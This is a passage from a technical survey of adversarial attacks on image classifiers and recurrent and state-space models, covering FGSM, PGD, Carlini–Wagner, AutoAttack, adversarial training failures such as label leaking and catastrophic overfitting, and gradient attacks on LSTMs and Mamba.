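The effect of restarts depends on the model. On an ImageNet classifier that Wong and colleagues had trained to resist attack, going from one start to ten lowered accuracy only from 43.46% to 43.43%. *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019) reports a larger effect on CIFAR-10. Raising the number of steps to 100 lowered a model's accuracy under attack from 57.4% to 57.2%, but an outside evaluation with 100 steps and 1,000 restarts lowered it to 52.9%. That evaluation computed up to 100,000 gradients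 per image and used only 1,000 test images, so sampling error of a point or two may account for some of the drop. In *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2025), PGD attacks on vision transformers succeeded more often when rerun with three random starts per input, but the ranking of the models stayed the same.

### Momentum

If the gradient keeps changing direction, PGD can zigzag or stall at a low peak. Momentum averages out these reversals by keeping a running direction $v$:

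$$v_{k+1} = \mu v_k + \frac{\nabla_x J(x_k, y)}{\lVert \nabla_x J(x_k, y) \rVert_1}, \qquad x_{k+1} = \text{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\big(x_k + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}(v_{k+1})\big).$$

The constant $\mu$ sets how much of the old direction carries over to each step. If a coordinate's slope keeps changing sign, its contributions to $v$ mostly cancel, while a steady slope builds up. Momentum still requires only one gradient per step. Steadier directions depend less on the details of one network, so the resulting examples transfer better to others. An attack of this type won both the targeted and untargeted attack competitions at NIPS 2017, where the attackers had no access to the defended models.

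### A random step before a single gradient

Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, kept the single gradient but moved the point at which the attacker computes it. Their attack, R+FGSM, first takes a random step of size $\alpha < \varepsilon$ and then spends the rest of the budget on a gradient step:

$$x' = x + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}(\mathcal{N}(0, I)), \qquad x_{\text{adv}} = x' + (\varepsilon - \alpha) \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_{x'} J(x', y)).$$

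The first step moves each coordinate up or down at random. If the loss is jagged right around the original input $x$, the gradient there describes only the jagged patch. The random step fixes this problem, while taking more gradient steps from $x$ may not. Against a normally trained Inception v3 at $\varepsilon = 16$, a one-step attack towards the least likely class produced an error rate of 69.6%. Using half the budget for a random step raised this to 80.0%, still with only one gradient computation. An attack with two gradient steps reached 86.3%.

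### Searching for the smallest change

Carlini and Wagner's attack looks for the smallest harmful change rather than the highest loss within a fixed budget. For the $L_2$ norm and an untargeted attack, it minimises

$$\lVert \delta \rVert_2^2 + c \cdot \max\Big(z_y(x+\delta) - \max_{i \neq y} z_i(x+\delta),\; 0\Big),$$

where the $z_i$ are the logits, the raw scores that the network converts into class probabilities. The second term is positive while the correct class still has the highest logit and zero once another class catches up. The constant $c$ balances the two terms. If it is too small, the search prefers a tiny change that leaves the answer correct, and if it is too large, the search accepts a bigger change than necessary. The attacker therefore runs the whole optimisation for several values of $c$ and keeps the smallest change that works. Nine values with 1,000 steps each, for example,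 take 9,000 gradient evaluations. In return, one run gives an estimate of $\rho(x)$, and with it a result for every budget at once.

The attack also repairs a numerical weakness in the usual cross-entropy loss, $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability of the correct class. The gradient of that loss is

$$\sum_{j \neq y} p_j \big(\nabla_x z_j - \nabla_x z_y\big).$$

When the network is almost certain of the correct answer, the probability $p_j$ of every wrong class is close to zero, and so is the gradient. If the correct logit leads by 110, the other probabilities are about $10^{-48}$, which single-precision arithmetic rounds to zero. The sign of zero is zero, so FGSM and PGD steps do not change the input. Multiplying all of a network's logits by a large constant can create this condition without changing any of the network's answers.

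Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, found a published CIFAR-10 defence whose gradients were zero for almost every coordinate. 100 steps of PGD achieved very little against it, but dividing the logits by a constant made the same attack effective. Carlini and Wagner's loss uses differences between logits, whose gradients do not shrink as the network grows more confident. That is why their attack fooled networks protected by defensive distillation, a training method that had defeated most other attacks, as *Closeness and Uncertainty Aware Adversarial Examples Detection in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020) recounts. Vanishing gradients may also explain why BIM stopped at 78% on Inception v3. The loss for the least likely class, by contrast, keeps a large gradient even when the network is very confident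 in the correct one.

### AutoAttack

Every attack described so far leaves choices to the experimenter, such as the step size, the loss and the number of starts, and a poor choice makes a defence look better than it is. Croce and Hein tried to remove these choices with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. An input counts as robust only if all four fail on it.

Two of the four are versions of Auto-PGD, which adjusts its own step size. It begins with steps of $2\varepsilon$, wide enough to cross the whole box, and mixes in a quarter of the previous movement as momentum. At set checkpoints, the first after 22% of the steps, it halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving. After each halving it resumes from the best point so far. The first version uses the cross-entropy loss. The second uses the difference of logits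 ratio,

$$\text{DLR} = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i \neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}},$$

where $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest logits. For logits of 10, 6 and 1 with the first class correct, the ratio is $-4/9$. Multiplying the logits by 100 changes Carlini and Wagner's difference from 4 to 400 but leaves the ratio at $-4/9$, so scaling cannot hide the gradient. AutoAttack uses a targeted form of this loss against nine wrong classes in turn.

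The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) reports that each step takes two forward passes and one backward pass. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients and only queries the model, so misleading gradients cannot affect it.

In Croce and Hein's comparison of attacks on 43 defended models, changing the loss lowered average accuracy by more than four points, while automatic step sizes lowered it by about one or two. The best fixed-step PGD left an average accuracy of 54.84% with cross-entropy and 50.47% with the new ratio loss. Auto-PGD, which sets its step size automatically, left 54.00% and 48.53%. When they ran AutoAttack, their full set of attacks, on over 50 classifiers from 35 papers, they measured lower accuracy than the original papers had reported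 in all but two cases, and by more than 10% for 13 models. They present AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences and do not claim it is the strongest possible attack.

The table compares the costs per input.

| Attack | Gradient evaluations | What it repairs |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1 | – |
| R+FGSM | 1 | A misleading gradient at the original input |
| BIM | 20 at $\varepsilon = 16$ | Overshooting a peak |
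| PGD | 500 with 50 steps and 10 starts | Dependence on one starting point |
| Momentum | 1 per step | Zigzagging and low peaks |
| Carlini–Wagner | Steps × values of $c$, often thousands | Vanishing gradients, dependence on one budget |
| AutoAttack | About 1,900, plus 5,000 queries | Poorly chosen settings, reliance on one kind of attack |

### Training on FGSM examples

The need for these stronger attacks became clear when researchers began to train networks on adversarial examples. Goodfellow and colleagues did this in 2014 by averaging the loss on each training image with the loss on its FGSM version:

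$$\tilde{J}(x, y) = \tfrac{1}{2} J(x, y) + \tfrac{1}{2} J\big(x + \varepsilon \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x J(x, y)),\, y\big).$$

Training a maxout network on adversarial examples that were continually updated to target its current version cut its error rate under FGSM from 89.4% to 17.9% on handwritten digits. Networks trained with random noise of the same maximum size still had error rates of 86.2% or 90.4% under FGSM, depending on the type of noise.

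In the same experiment, FGSM examples built on the original network caused an error rate of 19.6% on the newly trained network, slightly above the 17.9% from examples built on that network itself. An attacker with full access to the new network could also use the transferred examples, so the best attack with full access must cause an error rate of at least 19.6%. Applying FGSM directly to the new network was therefore not the best attack, though the gap of 1.7 points was easy to overlook.

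Madry and colleagues later replaced FGSM with PGD in training. The aim is to find weights $\theta$ that keep the worst loss in the box low:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon} J_\theta(x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

The attack approximates the inner maximum. Training against an $N$-step attack takes roughly $N$ times as long as ordinary training, whereas an epoch of FGSM training takes about as long as two ordinary epochs. Researchers kept returning to FGSM training because it was faster, despite the problems they found in it.

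### Label leaking

Kurakin and colleagues trained Inception v3 on FGSM examples from ImageNet. The trained model classified 87.0% of FGSM images correctly at $\varepsilon = 16$, compared with 76.6% of clean images. Since the attack raised the model's accuracy, it was clearly not finding the worst-case perturbations.

Kurakin and colleagues called the effect label leaking and traced it to FGSM's use of the correct label $y$. Suppose that an attack on a two-class model always adds roughly the same pattern to images of one class and subtracts it from images of the other. A network that sees enough attacked images can then learn to identify the label from the pattern. When they trained and tested with the least likely class instead, which does not require the true label, accuracy fell as expected, from 77.3% on clean images to 72.0% under attack. They therefore advised against testing robustness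 with FGSM on the true label and suggested using the network's own prediction instead.

The 2017 paper *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* observed label leaking even when the attack did not use true labels, and concluded that one-step adversarial training naturally produces it. In the networks it examined, a small move along the attack direction could lower the loss. If that conclusion is right, avoiding the true label removes one source of label leaking but cannot guarantee a meaningful test.

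The 2014 digit classifier also leaked labels, though much less. Kurakin and colleagues counted 79 leaked labels among 10,000 test images at $\varepsilon = 0.3$, too few to raise accuracy under attack above clean accuracy.

Adversarial training on ImageNet gave little protection against iterative attacks. The network trained on least-likely-class examples was 73.9% accurate against a one-step attack at $\varepsilon = 16$, but only 1.5% accurate against the iterative version of the same attack. A network without adversarial training was 0.7% accurate against the iterative version.

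### Gradient masking

Tramèr and colleagues explained this failure by noting that one-step training has two very different solutions. A network can have a low loss on FGSM examples either because no point in the box has a high loss, or because its gradients lead FGSM to harmless points while harmful ones remain elsewhere in the box. Both solutions satisfy the training objective equally well, since the loss is measured only at the point FGSM reaches. A good FGSM score is therefore weak evidence that the rest of the box is safe.

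To find out which solution training had reached, they compared the directions of one-step and multi-step attacks on Kurakin and colleagues' adversarially trained Inception v3. The average cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, was 0.02, compared with 0.13 for a normal Inception v3. The adversarially trained network's gradients were larger on average than the normal network's, at 0.17 against 0.10, so they had not vanished. Plots of the loss showed sharp curvature close to the data, so the gradient reflected a small bump and gave little information about the rest of the box.

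The attack results confirmed this. The table gives error rates for the adversarially trained Inception v3 at $\varepsilon = 16$, where every attack targeted the least likely class.

| Attack | Gradients | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| One step, full access | 1 | 26.6% |
| One step, transferred from Inception v4 | 1 | 36.3% |
| Two steps, full access | 2 | 58.3% |
| Random step, then one gradient step | 1 | 64.8% |

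The plain one-step attack barely changed the error rate, which was 22.0% on clean examples. Examples made for a different network caused more errors than examples made with full knowledge of this one. A random step followed by one gradient step also caused more errors than two gradient steps, so a random first step worked better than one that followed the gradient.

Tramèr and colleagues proposed generating some of the adversarial training examples on other, fixed networks, whose gradients cannot be distorted by the training. For a larger network, Inception ResNet v2, this reduced the highest error rate under transferred attacks from 34.5% to 27.0%, but it did not protect against iterative attacks with full access to the network. Training on R+FGSM, the improved one-step attack, does not solve the problem either. A digit classifier that they trained this way reached over 90% accuracy against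 R+FGSM but 18.0% against PGD with 20 steps.

### Catastrophic overfitting

Wong and colleagues showed in 2020 that one-step adversarial training can work after all, but can also fail within a few passes through the data. They trained CIFAR-10 classifiers with a perturbation budget of 8/255 and tested them with 50 steps of PGD from ten random starts.

| Training attack | Step size | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Training time (minutes) |
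|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the original image | 8/255 | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12.4 |
| The same, stopped early | 8/255 | 71.14% | 38.86% | 7.9 |
| FGSM from a random start | 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12.3 |
| FGSM from a random start | 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12.2 |
| FGSM from a random start | 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12.1 |
| PGD with 7 steps | – | 82.46% | 50.69% | 68.8 |

The random start here can fall anywhere in the box, unlike the start in R+FGSM, which moves each coordinate by a fixed amount. The early-stopping result shows that the failed network had earlier been fairly robust. Wong and colleagues named this loss of robustness catastrophic overfitting.

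Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) tracked one collapse in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*. Around epoch 23, the network's accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while its accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%, so the FGSM score alone would have looked like a sudden improvement.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion also tested Wong and colleagues' suggestion that random starts help by exposing the network to changes throughout the box, whereas plain FGSM always lands on a corner. They trained with a 10-step PGD attack but moved every change to a corner. Accuracy under attack was 50.64%, compared with 50.48% for ordinary PGD, so variety inside the box was unnecessary. They argue that random starts help because they make the average change shorter, and FGSM's linear approximation is better over short distances. With a budget of 8/255 and a step of 10/255, the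 average change is as long as a plain FGSM step of about 7/255. Plain FGSM training with that smaller step, stopped early, reached 45.35%, and training with random starts reached 45.60%.

On this account, random starts only postpone the problem, and the experiments agree. They extended the range in which training worked from 6/255 to 9/255, but at 10/255 accuracy under PGD was again 0%. To detect the underlying change, Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured gradient alignment, the average cosine between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point in the box around it:

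$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y),\,\eta}\big[\cos\big(\nabla_x J(x, y),\; \nabla_x J(x+\eta, y)\big)\big].$$

If the loss is linear in the box, FGSM is exact and gradient alignment equals 1. The alignment dropped sharply at the moment of collapse. GradAlign adds a term to the training loss that rewards high alignment. It prevented the collapse at larger budgets too and brought FGSM training closer to PGD training.

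### Explanations from 2025 and 2026

The collapse still occurs in current experiments. In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026), accuracy under 10-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% in a single epoch of FGSM training, while the network still withstood FGSM. To examine that epoch, the researchers saved the weights and a running average of them every 100 batches. They attribute the collapse to the weights drifting gradually in a direction that does not affect the training loss, which would explain why training logs give no warning.

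Individual examples may show signs of a coming collapse even if epoch averages do not. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) looked for "abnormal" adversarial examples, on which the attack step lowers the loss instead of raising it. A few of them appeared before the collapse. Penalising them during training prevented the collapse with little extra computation, which is stronger evidence that they help cause it than their early appearance alone. They also resemble the loss-lowering steps observed in 2017 in connection with label leaking.

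Other work looks at what the network learns. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor, a hidden pattern that triggers a particular response from a model. In this account, the network learns to recognise the FGSM change as a trigger, much as Kurakin and colleagues proposed for leaked labels. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) finds that the network almost completely loses features that several classes share. That finding describes the network before and after the collapse, so the loss could be a consequence of the collapse rather than its cause.

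These explanations operate at different levels and could all be true. *SORA* (2026) sorts the remedies into groups that include random starts, extra penalties in the training loss and step sizes that adapt during training, and it proposes an attack that takes curvature into account. Wong and colleagues (2020) took a simpler precaution. They ran a 5-step PGD attack on one batch of training images after each epoch and stopped training when accuracy suddenly dropped.

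### What FGSM is still good for

FGSM remains useful as a baseline. It needs one gradient per input, uses no random numbers and has no settings apart from the budget, so two laboratories with the same model and data should get the same result. Every input it breaks is a genuine failure of the model, so any stronger attack must succeed at least as often. A PGD attack that succeeds less often has a fault in its settings or its code.

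One step can also be the better choice when the attacker cannot see the target model. Kurakin and colleagues built adversarial examples on one copy of Inception v3 and tried them on another copy with different initial weights. At $\varepsilon = 16$, 56% of the successful FGSM examples also fooled the second copy, compared with 46% for BIM and 13% for the iterative least-likely class method. They suggest that iterative attacks overfit to one network's parameters. Wiyatno and colleagues report that when Kurakin and colleagues printed and photographed adversarial images, FGSM examples also remained adversarial most often, and iterative least-likely class examples least often.

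### Checks on an attack

Some results are impossible if an attack works properly, so seeing one means the attack is faulty. Athalye and colleagues listed several in *Obfuscated Gradients*, and Carlini and colleagues included similar checks in their 2019 guidelines. If an experiment fails any of these checks, its accuracy under attack is weak evidence of the model's robustness.

An iterative attack should do at least as well as a single step, because the attacker can keep the best point found so far, including the one FGSM finds. An attack with full access to the model should also do at least as well as one transferred from another model, but transferred attacks were more successful against the adversarially trained Inception v3.

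Increasing an attack's budget should never lower its success rate, because the larger box contains the smaller one. One-step attacks can fail this check even against ordinary networks. When Kurakin and colleagues attacked a normally trained Inception v3 with one step towards the least likely class, its accuracy was 27.2% at $\varepsilon = 8$ and 29.5% at $\varepsilon = 16$. The longer step must therefore have missed adversarial examples that the shorter one found. Under the iterative version of the attack, accuracy fell from 1.8% to 0.7%.

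With an unlimited budget, an attack must succeed on every input, because the attacker can replace the input with one from another class. For images with pixel values from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.5 already lets the attacker turn every image into the same uniform grey. The network gives that grey image a single label, so with ten equally common classes its true robust accuracy is at most 10%. An attack that leaves accuracy at 40% has therefore failed to find adversarial examples that exist.

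If random noise finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack misses, the gradients are misleading, and the experimenter should try a gradient-free attack.

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from the 2018 ICLR conference that claimed to withstand attackers with full access. Seven relied on misleading or unusable gradients, and new attacks broke six of these completely and one partially.

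An attack can pass the checks and still miss adversarial examples. Croce and Hein note that even papers that tried to follow the 2019 guidelines sometimes overestimated robustness. Attacks can also miss a few examples under favourable conditions. Wong and colleagues trained a digit classifier small enough that its robustness could be calculated exactly. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, PGD with 500 gradients per image left an accuracy of 97.53%, while the exact calculation gave 96.8%, so PGD failed to find an existing adversarial example for roughly seven images in every thousand.

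## How is the gradient attack carried through a recurrent network?

To run FGSM or PGD on a recurrent network, an attacker needs the gradient of the loss with respect to every input, including those from early time steps. The network's recurrent loop is an obstacle because the chain rule applies to calculations without loops. Papernot and colleagues removed the loop by unrolling the network into one copy per time step. They note that FGSM then works as it does on any other network, provided that the loss is differentiable and the inputs are continuous.

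### The gradient at an early step

In the simple recurrent network $h_t = \tanh(W h_{t-1} + U x_t + b)$, a small change to one state alters the next according to a Jacobian, the matrix of slopes of every output with respect to every input:

$$\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial h_{t-1}} = D_t W, \qquad D_t = \text{diag}(1 - h_t^2).$$

The diagonal matrix $D_t$ holds the slopes of the tanh function. The input $x_i$ first affects the state $h_i$, with slope $D_i U$, and then passes through every later state. If the network bases its answer on the last state $h_T$, the gradient at step $i$ is

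$$\nabla_{x_i} J = \big( D_T W \cdot D_{T-1} W \cdots D_{i+1} W \cdot D_i U \big)^{\top} \nabla_{h_T} J.$$

The product contains $T-i$ state-to-state Jacobians, so there are $T-1$ for the first input and none for the last. Backpropagation starts with the gradient at $h_T$ and multiplies it by one transposed Jacobian at each step back. A single backward pass therefore gives the gradients for all $T$ inputs, but it can't begin until the network has processed the whole sequence.

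Some networks use every state to make their prediction. Papernot and colleagues' film-review classifier, for example, averages the LSTM's outputs over all the words. The gradient at step $i$ is then a sum with one term for each state from $h_i$ onwards. The term for $h_i$ contains no state-to-state Jacobian, so an early word can influence the prediction even if later states quickly lose information about it.

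### How memory adds up small changes

A recurrence with a single number as its state shows what these products do. Let $h_t = w \cdot h_{t-1} + x_t$ and suppose that the attacker wants to raise the final state $h_T$. The slope of $h_T$ with respect to $x_i$ is $w^{T-i}$. For positive $w$ every slope is positive, so FGSM raises every input by $\varepsilon$, and the final state rises by

$$\varepsilon\,(1 + w + w^2 + \dots + w^{T-1}).$$

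The table uses $\varepsilon = 0.01$. For comparison, it also gives the standard deviation of the shift when each input moves by $+0.01$ or $-0.01$ at random.

| $w$ | FGSM shift, 50 steps | Random shift, 50 steps | FGSM shift, 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.07 | 2.0 |
| 1.05 | 2.1 | 0.36 | about 3,460 |

With $w = 0.9$, old changes decay as fast as the attacker adds new ones, so lengthening the sequence barely increases the shift. With $w = 1$, the shift grows in proportion to the length, and with $w = 1.05$ it grows exponentially. A longer sequence therefore helps the attacker only to the extent that the network retains earlier changes.

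Deka, Stipanović and Tomlin (2020) derive a similar result for nonlinear networks in *Dynamically Computing Adversarial Perturbations for Recurrent Neural Networks*. Their upper bound on how far an attack can push the hidden state has the sensitivity to the previous state in an exponent and the sensitivity to the input only as a multiplier, so the weights on the state matter more than the weights on the input.

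The memory also determines how much each input matters. With $w = 0.9$ and 50 steps, the last ten inputs produce 65% of the shift in the final state, and the first 25 produce 7%. FGSM still changes all 50 inputs by the full 0.01, including the first, where the slope is 0.006 and the change raises the final state by less than 0.0001.

Under a per-step $L_\infty$ budget, these nearly useless changes don't limit the changes at other steps, but they waste part of a budget set for the whole sequence. The FGSM change has a Euclidean length of $0.01 \times \sqrt{50} \approx 0.071$. If the attacker instead makes each change proportional to its slope and keeps the same total length, the final state rises by 0.16 instead of 0.10, and the largest single change is about 0.03, at the last step.

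Very small slopes can also cause errors in the sign step. If the slope for an input is a product of many small factors, it can round to zero, and FGSM then leaves that input unchanged. If the slope is just large enough not to round to zero, the input still gets a full step, even if rounding errors have given the slope the wrong sign.

### What saturated gates do to the gradient

A tanh unit saturates when its output is close to −1 or 1, where the curve is nearly flat. At $h_t = 0.99$, the factor $1 - h_t^2$ is about 0.02. If a unit stays at 0.99 for five steps and its weight on its own previous state is 1, the gradient through that connection shrinks to about three billionths of its original size.

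In an LSTM, the forget gate multiplies the gradient along the memory cell at each step by the same factor as it multiplies a change to the memory. A forget gate near 1 therefore preserves most of the gradient, much like $w = 1$ in the linear recurrence. At 0.999, about 90% of the gradient remains after 100 steps. A forget gate near 0 cuts off nearly all of the gradient to earlier inputs along this path.

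The slope of a gate with respect to its input is $\sigma(1-\sigma)$, which is at most 0.25 and is close to zero when the gate is almost fully open or fully closed. Small changes to the input then have little effect on the gate, so part of the resulting robustness is real. But the gradient does not show what a larger change would do.

Suppose a gate reads 128 numbers with weights of $0.5$ or $-0.5$ and receives a total input of −8, which makes it 0.0003 open. An attacker who can change each number by $\varepsilon = 0.1$ can raise the total by $128 \times 0.5 \times 0.1 = 6.4$, to −1.6, which makes the gate 0.17 open. A linear estimate from the gradient at −8 gives an opening of only 0.0025.

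If the 128 numbers affected only this gate, FGSM would still move them in the right direction, because the sigmoid always increases with its input. In an LSTM, they also feed the other gates and the candidate. The gradient sums all of these effects, and a saturated gate contributes so little that the other effects usually determine the gradient's sign. The attack may then miss an adversarial example that depends on opening the gate. This form of gradient masking can arise in ordinary training, without any defence. A loss based on logits fixes vanishing gradients at an overconfident output, but it does not fix this problem, because the small factor lies inside the network.

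### The forward derivative

FGSM uses the gradient of a single number, the loss. Papernot and colleagues also adapted an earlier method of theirs that uses the forward derivative, the Jacobian of the network's outputs with respect to its inputs:

$$J_f[i, j] = \frac{\partial y_j}{\partial x_i}.$$

Each entry of the Jacobian gives the effect of input step $i$ on output step $j$. Entries with $i > j$ are zero, because a recurrent network that reads forwards cannot use an input before it arrives. The loss gradient is a weighted sum of these entries over all the outputs, so it combines effects that the Jacobian keeps separate. Backpropagation computes the loss gradient in one backward pass, but the Jacobian needs a pass for each output number. A network with ten output steps of three numbers each therefore needs 30 passes.

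FGSM changes every input slightly to raise the overall loss, while the forward derivative suits an attacker who wants to change only a few inputs, or to alter one part of the output and leave the rest alone. To alter output step $j$, the attacker looks for inputs with a large slope for step $j$ and small slopes for the other steps. For a two-class classifier, the slopes for one class are enough, since lowering one probability raises the other. Papernot and colleagues used this simpler version to choose replacement words in film reviews.

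They tested the full version on a small recurrent network that converts one sequence into another. The training data were 100 synthetic pairs of sequences, each ten steps long, with five numbers per input step and three per output step. They drew the numbers at random, then made certain output values depend strongly on the input one or two steps earlier. After training, they tried to change the first value at output step 5 and the third value at output step 8. Large changes to two input values, one at step 4 and one at step 6, were enough. These inputs come one and two steps before the targeted outputs, which matches the lags built into the data, so the Jacobian had identified the right connections.

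Papernot and colleagues show an example in a graph, but they give no success rate and leave a quantitative evaluation to future work. The task also required memory of only two steps back, so the experiment provides little evidence about tasks that require longer memory.

Their rule for the direction of each change also needs a correction. It multiplies the sign of the slope by the sign of the target value, so if the output is 2 and the target is 1, it raises the output away from the target. Using the sign of the target minus the output, instead of the sign of the target, would move the output toward the target whether it starts above or below.

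### Computing the change as the input arrives

An attacker who adds noise to live speech can't wait for the end of the sentence, as backpropagation through an unrolled network requires. Deka and colleagues treat the network as a system to be steered, as a control engineer would, and compute each change from the current input and the current hidden state. They choose a function $S(h)$ that grows as the state moves away from the region for the correct class. At each step they then add

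$$\delta_t = \alpha \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_{x_t} S(h_t)\big),$$

where $\alpha$ is the budget per step. This is FGSM applied to a single step of the network. The calculation takes the same time at every step, however long the sequence is, and it takes earlier changes into account because they have already altered the hidden state.

The attack is greedy because it ignores how later steps will alter the effect of each change. In the linear recurrence with positive $w$, it makes the same changes as FGSM. With $w = -0.9$, however, the effect of a change switches sign at each later step. FGSM on the unrolled network therefore alternates between raising and lowering the inputs and shifts the final state by 0.10, while a greedy attack that always raises the current state shifts it by only 0.005.

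Deka and colleagues compared their attack with one from optimal control, which computes all the changes together. In the one example they show, a randomly generated signal, the two attacks changed sign at about the same moments and both succeeded.

They also prove that, under certain conditions, a refined version of the attack must succeed, meaning that the attacked hidden state moves steadily away from the original one. This version adjusts each change until it agrees with the average slope over that change. For very small changes, this gives the same direction as the gradient.

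The main condition is that two different states keep moving apart even if the attacker stops. For a tanh network, Deka and colleagues write this as a requirement on every unit $i$:

$$\frac{1}{1 - \tanh^2(a_i)} + \sum_{j \neq i} |W_{ij}| < W_{ii},$$

where $a_i$ is the total input to the unit. The unit's weight on its own previous state must outweigh its weights on all the other units plus a term that grows with saturation. That term is 1 for an unsaturated unit, about 5 when the output is 0.9, and about 50 when it is 0.99.

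The inequality cannot hold for every state with coordinates between −1 and 1, although Deka and colleagues want it to. Some state in this range always makes $a_i$ at least as large in absolute value as $W_{ii}$. The first term is then at least $1 + W_{ii}^2$, which is greater than $W_{ii}$. This is expected because two states confined between −1 and 1 cannot move apart indefinitely. The guarantee can therefore apply only while the states stay in a less saturated region.

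A version of the attack that is faster to compute also requires that the input can immediately affect any difference between the two states. Deka and colleagues call this condition very mild when the input and the hidden state have the same size. In all four of their test networks, the hidden state was larger than the input, so there were some differences the input could not immediately affect. Even when all the conditions hold, the theorems guarantee only that the hidden states separate, so the two states may still produce the same label.

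In practice the attacks often worked without the guarantee. One test used a simple recurrent network that read handwritten digits one row of pixels at a time. Its accuracy fell from 96% on the original images to 61% with changes of 0.05 per pixel, 30% with 0.1 and 10% with 0.3, which is no better than guessing. In another test, on recordings from wearable motion sensors, the attack's success rate ranged from 21% for people lying down to 100% for people sitting or standing.

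### State-space models

Many newer recurrent designs are state-space models, which update their hidden state with a linear formula:

$$h_t = \bar{A} h_{t-1} + \bar{B} x_t, \qquad y_t = C h_t.$$

S4, an early model of this type, uses the same matrices at every step. The slope of $y_t$ with respect to $x_i$ is then $C \bar{A}^{\,t-i} \bar{B}$, so powers of the matrix $\bar{A}$ replace the powers of $w$ in the linear recurrence. A full model stacks several such layers with nonlinear functions between them, so FGSM is not exact for the whole model.

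Mamba, a later design, calculates $B$, $C$ and a step size $\Delta$ from the current input. The step size works much like an LSTM's gates. In the simplest case, where the state is a single number, $\bar{A} = e^{-\Delta}$ and $\bar{B} = 1 - e^{-\Delta}$, so a small $\Delta$ keeps nearly all of the old state and adds little of the new input. An attacker who changes an input can therefore change both what the model stores and how much it forgets.

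Gradient attacks also work on these models. Qi, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models*, fed images to five designs as sequences of pixels, 784 steps long for MNIST and 1,024 for CIFAR-10. DSS and S5 are variants of S4, and Mega adds attention, the mechanism transformers use to compare all positions in a sequence. The table gives accuracy under a 10-step PGD attack and then AutoAttack, with a budget of 0.3 for MNIST and 0.031 for CIFAR-10. TRADES is a form of adversarial training that penalises differences between a model's outputs on original and attacked inputs.

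| Model | MNIST, normal training | MNIST, TRADES | CIFAR-10, PGD training |
|---|---|---|---|
| S4 | 4.57% / 0.07% | 99.11% / 89.01% | 36.19% / 30.90% |
| DSS | 7.34% / 0.23% | 98.97% / 89.46% | 37.31% / 31.65% |
| S5 | 3.66% / 0.29% | 98.17% / 81.15% | 31.49% / 28.89% |
| Mega | 9.54% / 0.25% | 99.05% / 11.09% | 40.53% / 25.79% |
| Mamba | 25.53% / 0.09% | 98.86% / 53.03% | 35.98% / 33.07% |

After normal training, Mamba looks far more robust than the others under PGD, but AutoAttack breaks it almost completely. This suggests that Mamba's gradients mislead PGD, although Qi and colleagues propose that its input-dependent parameters help it adapt to adversarial examples. Mega, which uses attention, is the most robust model on CIFAR-10 under PGD and the least robust under AutoAttack, but it leads under both attacks after TRADES training. Ranking these designs by PGD alone is therefore unreliable.

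After PGD training on MNIST, S4 classified 53% of the original images correctly but 99.9% of the attacked ones, and AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to 0.3%. The model had probably learned to recognise the attack, as in the label leaking that Kurakin and colleagues described.

Qi and colleagues give upper and lower bounds on how much an attack changes a state-space layer's output. For models with fixed matrices, both bounds depend on the eigenvalues of $\bar{A}$, and the lower bound grows with sequence length if the attacker's changes to the input do not average to zero. The researchers conclude that adversarial training cannot remove this output error.

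Mamba's formula for $\bar{B}$ divides by $\Delta$, but it also contains a factor that shrinks just as fast as $\Delta$ approaches zero. In the simplest case, $\bar{B} = 1 - e^{-\Delta}$, which goes to zero, so the division alone doesn't support their warning that the error may explode. Better evidence of a problem comes from their measurements after TRADES training, when the difference between original and attacked inputs grew more than 40-fold as it passed through Mamba's state-space component, far more than in the other models.

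### Are they more robust than transformers?

Two studies compared vision models based on Mamba with Swin, a transformer with a similar layered structure. Du, Li and Xu (2024), in *Understanding Robustness of Visual State Space Models for Image Classification*, attacked both on ImageNet with perturbations of at most 1/255. Under FGSM, the Mamba-based VMamba was 14.8 percentage points more accurate than Swin at the smallest model size and 4.1 points more accurate at the largest. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Visual State Space Models* (2024) also found an advantage for Mamba-based models over Swin at the two smaller sizes, but not at the largest.

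Du and colleagues blocked the gradient through individual parts of VMamba during a 5-step PGD attack. Blocking the gradient through $B$ weakened the attack, as removing correct information normally should, but blocking it through $\Delta$ made the attack stronger on the larger models.

| Size | Swin under PGD | VMamba under PGD | VMamba, gradient through $\Delta$ blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 7.3% | 28.3% | 31.9% |
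| Small | 18.3% | 34.5% | 27.8% |
| Base | 21.6% | 33.8% | 23.2% |

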